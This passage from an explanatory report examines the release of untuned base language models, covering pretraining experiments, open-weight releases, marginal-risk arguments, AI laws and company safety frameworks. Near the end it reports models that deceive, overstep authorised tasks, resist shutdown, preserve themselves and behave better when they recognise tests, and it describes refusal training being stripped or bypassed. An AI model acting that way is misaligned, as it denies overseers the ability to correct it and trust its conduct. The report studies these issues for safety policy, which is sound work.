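The first column may partly reflect familiarity, since each of those scenarios had almost 3,000 matching documents about good behaviour. The second column is better evidence, and it showed just as large a relative improvement. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones.

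The effect persisted after all the models went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The developer does not need to restart training from scratch to get this effect. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base model training, with a tenth as much synthetic text, gave a rate of 15.2% after tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. This late addition resembles Anthropic's later training on documents about its constitution.

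The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, and some individual scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were present throughout. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, so some of these differences may be chance.

Tice and colleagues describe their tests as simplistic. Choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task with tools, which these small models could not have attempted. The held-back scenarios also had the same format as the others, and Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 showed that a model can score better on familiar scenarios with little improvement elsewhere. In a separate experiment, the added documents did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow examples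 of bad behaviour.

Tuning also had some unexpected effects. It slightly raised the rate of bad choices in the model trained on good examples, possibly because the safety data dealt with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AIs. After tuning, the model trained on bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, and the researchers suggest that its bad behaviour was easier to correct. They did not test whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can teach a model to cheat even if it has read about well-behaved AIs.

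## Who has released untuned models, and the case for and against

Developers published untuned language models before ChatGPT existed, and several still do. The good or harm a release does depends partly on how the model was trained and who can use it.

### Kinds of model and kinds of access

A raw base model has had no post-training, so anyone who wants its help, for a good purpose or a bad one, first has to prompt or fine-tune it to respond to requests.

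Some models have learned skills in post-training but no rules of conduct. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in handling harmful requests.

At a given level of ability, a helpful-only model is probably the riskiest of these to publish, because a person with a harmful request needs to do no extra work. Developers use such models in training, and build similar ones to test how much harm a planned release could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes versions of gpt-oss-120b that the company fine-tuned for dangerous work in biology and hacking but did not release. Members of the public also make their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

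Developers also differ in how they give access to untuned models. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. With a hosted service, the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests and answers, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. A developer can also restrict access to vetted researchers, by giving them accounts on a hosted service or sending them the weights. OpenAI kept the weights when it let Zhao and colleagues test the base version of GPT-4. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum.

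### From GPT-3 to Olmo 3

From 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a base model, through a hosted service and kept the weights private. In 2022 it made the InstructGPT models the default on that service. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several models from the next few years that outside researchers could study directly. Meta published OPT in May 2022 with a logbook of its training, and a community project released BLOOM two months later. Pythia, a set of models of different sizes, followed in April 2023.

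In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 alongside the tuned R1, so researchers could compare the two.

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and, as Lambert notes, published the training data and code as well as the weights. A researcher who sees Olmo 3 Base refuse a request can therefore search the data for similar refusals, which outsiders can't do for LLaMA or Mistral 7B.

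### Trinity-Large-TrueBase

Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, released Trinity-Large-TrueBase in January 2026. According to its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the model has 398 billion parameters and had been trained on 10 trillion tokens when the company saved it. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and use only 4 of them for each token, so about 13 billion parameters are active at a time.

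Developers usually make smaller training updates towards the end of pretraining, a stage called annealing, and many add instruction data around the same time. Arcee saved TrueBase before annealing and lists no instruction data in the model's training text. Arcee argues in its blog post *Trinity Large* that most models released as "base" have already been trained on some instruction data, so researchers rarely get to examine what a large model learned from pretraining alone.

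The card recommends TrueBase for studying how behaviour emerges in pretraining, for interpretability research (examining a model's internals), for experiments on how the model chooses its experts, and for fine-tuning in specialised fields. It warns that the model is "not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone", that it may behave in raw or unstable ways, and that fine-tuning it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. TrueBase was trained on passages of at most 8,192 tokens, so it is not suited to long documents. Its Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what people use the model for.

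TrueBase's pretraining data is less raw than its name suggests. Arcee AI reports that its data partner, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full 17-trillion-token dataset. The stages after TrueBase used only 7 trillion tokens, so if all the synthetic text went into training, at least a trillion tokens of it came before the TrueBase checkpoint. VentureBeat describes this text as mostly web pages that a model rewrote more concisely, rather than imitations of a chatbot's answers. Rewriting may still leave traces of the model's own style.

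Arcee also published the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, *Trinity-Large-Base*. Its model card lists no instruction data either, so the main differences between the two checkpoints are the extra 7 trillion tokens and the annealing. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | TrueBase (10 trillion tokens) | Base (17 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 81.0 | 83.3 |
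| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 65.2 |

The later training added 2 points on trivia and 17 on competition mathematics. TrueBase therefore shows what the model had learned roughly three-fifths of the way through pretraining, before it gained much of its skill at reasoning. Arcee AI suggests TrueBase for people studying pretraining and the finished base model for people who want to fine-tune.

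Arcee AI says the whole effort cost $20 million and produced four models in six months. VentureBeat reported that the company had raised just under $50 million in total. Arcee AI has since added a tuned reasoning model, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, so researchers can now compare four checkpoints from one family.

### Who published base versions in 2026

Other leading developers of open-weight models differ on whether to include a base version. The table also covers gpt-oss, from the previous August.

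| Model family | Developer | Date | Base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | No |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | Yes, two checkpoints |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | For some sizes |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Yes, for both sizes |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | None listed |

DeepSeek offers both V4 models in base and tuned versions. The larger base model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as TrueBase, and comes with the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek's model card gives benchmark scores for the base models but no reason for releasing these models.

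Alibaba's Qwen team published base models for only some sizes of Qwen3.5 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#19)*). According to the model card for the base model with 35 billion parameters, Qwen intends it for fine-tuning, research and development, "not direct interaction". This "pre-trained only" model is still partly prepared for chat, because it has been trained on the special markers that separate turns, so fine-tuning it into an assistant takes less compute.

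Z.ai has become less open with its untuned models. It released base versions of GLM-4.5 in 2025, according to the *GLM 4.5 Base* card, but its *GLM-5* collection contains only tuned models, with no explanation. Thinking Machines lists only tuned weights for Inkling, and a user soon asked on the *Inkling* discussion page whether it would publish the base model too.

In its introduction to gpt-oss, OpenAI presents two reasoning models and does not mention a base version. It stresses that it trained them to refuse a wide range of requests, which a base version would not have learned to do. That may be why OpenAI left one out, though it does not say so. Competition is another possible motive, since a rival can build a product on a good base model without paying for pretraining. A researcher later modified the smaller gpt-oss model to behave more like a base model, according to VentureBeat's *This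 researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*.

Meta's Llama series had been one of the main sources of open base models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as its first without open weights. By October, Lambert was listing an open version of Muse Spark, whose licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Meta.

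Few people download base models when a tuned version is available. Hugging Face's page for DeepSeek-V4 at one point showed 11,400 downloads of the larger base model and 2.97 million of its tuned counterpart. For the smaller model, the figures were 11,900 and 1.72 million. In both cases, the base model made up less than 1% of the downloads. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model many times or serve a million people from a single copy.

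### What researchers and developers gain

Many experiments on the effects of tuning needed a base model and a tuned model from the same family. Karouzos and colleagues could trace where Olmo 3's outputs lost variety because the Allen Institute had published a checkpoint from each stage. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on gpt-oss. Safety researchers also need such pairs, because a fault from pretraining needs a different fix from one introduced by tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

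Small base models are enough for some of this research, but reinforcement learning works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds, so a study of reasoning on hard problems needs a capable base model. That need is the best argument for releasing base models on the scale of TrueBase and DeepSeek-V4.

A base model also lets developers try other tuning methods without the effects of earlier post-training. Lanchantin and colleagues began with a Llama model that Meta had already post-trained, so their DPO results may partly depend on Meta's choices. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Anyone who fine-tunes Inkling therefore starts with behaviors it may have picked up from those models.

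VentureBeat extends this argument to banks and other regulated companies, which could audit TrueBase and then align it to their own rules. Companies do have reasons to want a model they control, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) mentions audits, hosting the model on the company's own systems, and knowing where the data came from. But most of these are reasons for open weights in general, and a tuned open-weight model meets many of them. An audit of the base model also reveals little about how the product will behave after fine-tuning, so the company would still have to test the finished model. The company would also have to teach the base model everything that post-training normally supplies, including refusals and tool use.

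Variety is a narrower benefit. It helps when simulating a survey, for example, but its value is doubtful in fiction, where the Olmo base model's more varied stories were also weaker.

Some people want untuned models because they do not want one company to decide what a model will and won't say. Lambert lists freedom and the fear of concentrated power among the main reasons people support open models. A base model leaves more of these decisions to whoever tunes it, so several groups can tune the same model differently and users can choose between the results. It is still not neutral, because someone chose the pretraining text that shaped its behavior.

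### Refusals, unsuspecting users and recall

The obvious objection to releasing an untuned model is that it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Models with some post-training are more concerning than raw base models because they are easier to use.

Alignment tuning also covers much more than refusals. According to the *Inkling* model card, Thinking Machines tested the model before release to see whether it flattered users, manipulated them, encouraged emotional dependence or agreed with delusions. A base model has had no training against these behaviors. If a small company puts one behind a chat window, its customers may not know that it differs from other chatbots.

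So far this seems to be uncommon with large models. At two bytes per parameter, TrueBase's weights take up about 800 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Hugging Face lists no company offering Qwen's 35-billion-parameter base model as a service. The danger is greater with small base models, which run on an ordinary laptop, and with third-party versions published without an explanation of how they were trained. Clear names and warnings like Arcee's help the person who downloads the weights, but a product's customers never see them.

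Developers also cannot recall published weights, whether the model is tuned or untuned. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could withdraw an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and return to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nor can developers monitor how people use downloaded copies or check who those people are. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but Lambert notes that many of these terms have never been tested in court.

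The fact that a release can't be undone matters more for a base model, because its abilities may not be apparent when it is released. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek described the training that had turned its base model into R1-Zero. Anyone who had tested the base model only as published would have badly underestimated what others could make of it. A developer therefore has to fine-tune a base model for the dangerous task before testing it, and a better training method may still appear later.

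### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open releases reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no release})$$

If an attacker has a 5% chance of success with existing tools and a 6% chance with the new model, the new model's marginal risk is one percentage point.

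OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, using its own advanced training methods, and concluded that the model still fell short of its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and for cyber risk. It also ran its biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most of the tests at least one of these models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without any special training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

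Thinking Machines used a similar test for Inkling in 2026. It evaluated versions of the model with refusals suppressed and found no "material uplift" over the open-weight models already available. Lambert argued in *gpt-oss*, an August 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter, that the marginal risks of open text models had turned out smaller than many people feared.

The comparison is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose each new model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, and every developer considers 5% immaterial. After ten releases, the best open model is 63% more useful to an attacker than the one at the start, because $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. Özcan and colleagues make the same complaint about gpt-oss, saying that OpenAI measured it against a changing baseline, by its own rules and without outside oversight. A fixed limit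 on dangerous ability, like the "High" threshold that OpenAI also used, avoids this problem if the developer does not change the limit.

The argument also depends on every developer testing its models. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable evaluations. If one of those models was more dangerous than anyone realised, it still became part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

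The comparison also depends on timing. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a rival would soon publish an equally capable model, holding one back only delays the risk. Some delay is still useful because it gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and laboratories time to tighten screening of DNA orders. OpenAI's results from 2025 are also of little use for judging a base model released today, because both the models and the baseline have changed.

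The argument for releasing a base model is much stronger when the developer is already publishing the tuned weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its tuning cheaply, so a tuned release may protect little more than an untuned one against determined misuse. DeepSeek's V4 base models probably added little risk beyond that of the tuned versions released with them. Whether DeepSeek should have published the tuned weights is a separate and more important question. A developer worried about attackers who have the weights would do better to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, which protects both versions.

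### Ordinary users and hosted models

Most people use a model as it comes, so its default behaviour matters even if an expert could change it. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with eight other tuned models, five of them with open weights. All nine scored at least 98% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. On the adversarial prompts in another test, FORTRESS, scores ranged from 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96% for Claude Fable 5. Tuned models evidently refuse plain harmful requests reliably and disguised ones less consistently, and people who ask for something dangerous on impulse will usually ask plainly.

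This is a good reason to make the tuned version the default and label the base version clearly, as DeepSeek and Arcee do. It is a weaker reason to withhold the base version, since the people who need the defaults seldom download it. Tuned models may also need additional protection. Thinking Machines advises developers to add filters around Inkling because the model sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play.

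Users of hosted models, by contrast, never receive the weights, so they cannot simply remove the tuning, and the developer can add filters that users cannot switch off. People still find prompts that get past these protections, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have also undone safeguards through services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. But the protections do make attacks harder.

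In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that, before it applied safeguards, the model had probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities. The marginal risk of releasing such a model untuned is measured against the service with safeguards. Releasing the untuned weights openly would remove every layer of protection at once, and the existence of weaker open models would not make up for that. Hosting the untuned version behind filters would be safer, since the developer could still watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but the filters would have to stop everything the model no longer refused.

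Vetted access offers some of the research benefits at lower risk. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future give the weights of some models only to verified users with approved purposes. But one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public, as LLaMA's leak shows. Hosted access for vetted researchers, like Zhao and colleagues' access to GPT-4's base version, avoids that danger. It gives researchers less independence, since the developer decides who gets in and can end the access at any time. Researchers also usually cannot examine the model's internals.

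## What laws and company policies require before release

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, two of the main laws on powerful models in force in December 2026, do not require alignment tuning as such. Both require developers to disclose facts about their models and, for the most powerful ones, to address the risk of serious harm, but they let developers choose how. China's rules come closer to requiring tuning, because they set standards for the answers a public chatbot gives. Many companies also have their own safety policies, which sometimes go further than the law.

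### The EU's duties for every general-purpose model

The AI Act covers any "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition does not mention following instructions or refusing requests, so a base model can qualify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act even if its training exceeded that amount. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

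The European Commission's *Article 53*, the Act's text as amended to July 2026, gives the provider (normally the developer) four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and show it to regulators on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
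- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The provider has to record its test results, but Article 53 sets no pass mark. A model that answers every harmful request can comply.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. To qualify for this exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying, and its provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. A research-only licence does not qualify. Neither does one that requires some companies to get a separate commercial licence, so the open version of Meta's Muse Spark may well not be exempt. The European Commission allows proportionate licence terms that restrict dangerous uses, and checks on who downloads the model, provided they do not discriminate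 unfairly.

The Act can apply to a base model even if its developer calls it a research release. The definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but uploading one to a public repository in the course of commercial activity puts it on the market, even if it is free. The Commission also treats everything a developer makes from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a base checkpoint and the chatbot tuned from it share one set of duties.

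### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example by submitting benchmark results. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

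The open-source exemption does not apply to these models, and their providers have further duties. *Article 55*, in a copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The duty to mitigate is as close as the Act comes to requiring alignment tuning of a general-purpose model. Tuning can help a provider meet this duty, but it cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk category, because the European Commission considers what the model could do without its developer's safeguards.

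A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises the commitment: signatories promise appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life to keep the remaining systemic risk acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* lists examples from the code, including fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases, starting with registered users of a hosted service, so refusal training is one option among several. The code's criteria also include whether mitigations can withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning, which is hard to achieve with refusal training when a model's weights are open.

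Signatories must normally let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers can therefore use an untuned or helpful-only version in their safety work even if they never release it to the public.

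Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Regulators could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall cannot remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

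The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the duties for general-purpose models. It also added a restriction on output, a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The ban applies to systems, meaning finished products, and has little bearing on a base model that produces only text.

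### California and New York

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" must also have had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

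Anyone who deploys a new frontier model must publish a short transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations and decide whether to deploy.

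Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law covers making a model available for others to copy or modify. Giving a third party the model mainly for evaluation does not count, so a large developer could give an untuned model to vetted testers without first publishing a transparency report.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but lets the developer decide what the framework requires. A company that promises safeguards for a dangerous model and then releases it without them therefore breaks the law as well as its own policy. This gives companies some incentive to promise little, which the law counters only by making them publish the framework so that others can criticise it.

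The definition of catastrophic risk also affects the marginal-risk argument. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as a large language model). A developer can therefore cite a biology textbook, but not last year's open-weight model, to show that information is already available. For information, at least, this keeps each release from raising the baseline against which developers judge the next one.

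New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires developers' frameworks to cover nearly the same topics. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with generally 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and can apply to a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

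Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so filing it is closer to registration than to a safety approval. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that ban with disclosure and reporting duties.

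### TrueBase against the thresholds

Arcee AI's Trinity-Large-TrueBase shows what these laws mean for an untuned model. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token: about two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to change its parameters. TrueBase uses about 13 billion parameters for each token and had seen 10 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{12}) = 7.8 \times 10^{23}$$

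| Threshold | Operations | TrueBase's compute in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ | 7.8 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | About one-thirteenth |
| California and New York, frontier model | $10^{26}$ | About 1/128 |

The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it uses the total parameter count. The guidelines' more general method counts the operations performed in training, which for a mixture-of-experts model means using only the active parameters. Using TrueBase's total of 398 billion parameters instead would give $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly put it above the systemic-risk threshold.

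Since the Commission treats the whole training run as one model, the full 17 trillion tokens are a better basis for the systemic-risk test. Using them brings the estimate to $1.3 \times 10^{24}$, still well below the threshold. For this test, a provider must also count the computing power used to generate any non-public synthetic training text. If the models that generated DatologyAI's 8 trillion synthetic tokens also processed as much source text, they would have needed about 270 billion active parameters to push the total past $10^{25}$, which is probably far more than rewriting web pages requires.

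TrueBase therefore probably counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, without a presumption of systemic risk. Arcee released it in January 2026, so the duties applied at once. The Apache 2.0 licence meets the Act's open-source terms, and Arcee has published the weights, the architecture and a description of the model's uses and limits. If that information is detailed enough, Arcee is exempt from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with regulators. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on Arcee for this model, and none of the three laws requires Arcee to tune it.

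A company that fine-tunes TrueBase into a chatbot would probably not take on the duties of a model provider either. Under the guidelines, a company normally takes on those duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For TrueBase, that threshold is $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about $7.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold.

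The company would be responsible for the chatbot as an AI system. According to Wilson Sonsini, transparency rules in force since August 2026 require such systems to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and to put a machine-readable mark on generated content. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. But the company doesn't have to give the underlying model alignment tuning, or tell users that it has had none. Stricter duties will apply to some uses, such as screening job applicants, when the delayed high-risk rules take effect.

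### China's rules for public services

China regulates the service more than the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers must prevent prohibited content, including violence, obscenity and incitement to overthrow the state. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and algorithm registration.

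In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set numeric thresholds for the assessment. Providers had to test their model on two sets of questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

A raw base model would almost certainly fail such a test. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused only about half of harmful requests, though on different questions. A provider could in principle pass by putting filters around an untuned model, since the requirement concerns results, but it would have a strong practical reason to tune.

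This also helps explain how Chinese companies can publish base models while running heavily controlled chatbots. DeepSeek can post base weights for developers to download, but anyone who turns them into a public service in China has to meet the rules for such services.

### The federal position in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a study President Biden had ordered in 2023. The NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights at that time nor ruled out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. The report mainly covers open weights in general and does not propose a separate rule for untuned models.

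President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Özcan and colleagues note that the US government had come to see advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable, partly because companies and governments around the world build on whichever models are available.

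The debate in 2026 moved towards accepting some controls on AI, but not a general licensing system. In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An administration with that position seems unlikely to forbid a company to publish a model because it lacks alignment tuning. For now, state law matters more to American developers, and it applies only to the largest models.

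### How company frameworks decide

Company policies address more directly whether a particular model is safe to release. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies typically define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm. Companies promise that if a model reaches a threshold, they will protect its weights more strongly, take measures against misuse, and not deploy it until these protections are in place. Some policies also set conditions for halting development.

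To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A tuned model may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, even though it could answer correctly. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, therefore calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, even if the company has to make one specially. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives no scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on its chemistry and biology tests because the model refused too often.

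OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. By November 2026 OpenAI had stricter requirements, which it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* were slowing its releases.

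Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework also separates what a model can do from how risky a particular release would be. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards, meaning it could not rule out that public use would contribute to the chemical and biological threats in the framework. Meta could deploy the model only after showing that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

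Meta gave Muse Spark this rating even though open models came close to it on some tests. On questions about the hardest steps in making a biological weapon, one of three unnamed open models scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0. On carrying out an operation, both scored 92.0. On chemical threats, Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3. Meta's threshold was based partly on the model's absolute ability, whereas a company that looked only at marginal risk might have seen little reason for concern in the biology result.

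Meta relied on three safeguards: refusals, systems that detect persistent misuse, and longer-term monitoring of suspicious users. Its conclusion covers Muse Spark as deployed in Meta AI, the company's own assistant, where all three work together. The last two depend on Meta running the model. The next table compares how well the main kinds of safeguard work in different releases.

| Safeguard | Hosted tuned model | Published tuned weights | Published base weights |
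|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works, but some prompts get past it | Users can cheaply remove it | Absent |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer controls them | Only if whoever runs the model adds them | Only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring and suspending accounts | Developer controls it | Lost to the developer | Lost to the developer |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data | Works, unless someone supplies the knowledge | Resists moderate fine-tuning | Resists moderate fine-tuning |

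Safeguards can fail even when the developer hosts the model. When another AI model attacked Muse Spark over several turns of conversation, it got content that broke Meta's policy in 44.6% of cases. But the developer can patch weaknesses in a hosted model, and Meta says it patched most of the valid attacks found by an outside team before launch.

A framework for open-weight models should discount any safeguard that a user can remove. If a model is below the framework's threshold without safeguards, publishing a base version adds little danger of the kinds the framework covers. If the model is above the threshold without them, refusal training alone is a weak justification for publishing even the tuned version.

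### A tuned model held back over its conduct

Companies may also hold back a tuned model because of how it behaves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

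OpenAI cancelled a product because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly even after alignment tuning, which shows that tuning does not by itself make a model fit for release. The cancellation also went beyond what SB 53 requires, since the law demands transparency but sets no maximum rate of deception.

Companies evidently have no common standard for the conduct they will accept in a released model. Meta released Muse Spark although the model showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist shutdown in controlled tests. It scored 47.7 on a test of agentic misalignment, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta judged these tendencies acceptable because the model lacked the abilities it would need to escape control. Meta's case and OpenAI's are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's model was newer and each company used its own tests.

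Tests of conduct are also less reliable than tests of capability, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. Meta found signs that this had changed the results of 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision.

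A developer cannot test a base model's conduct the way it would test a tuned model's, because the results would depend mostly on the prompt. The developer has to decide whether to release the base model based on what it can do and who will get it, and leave tests of conduct until someone has tuned it.

### Conditions for an untuned release

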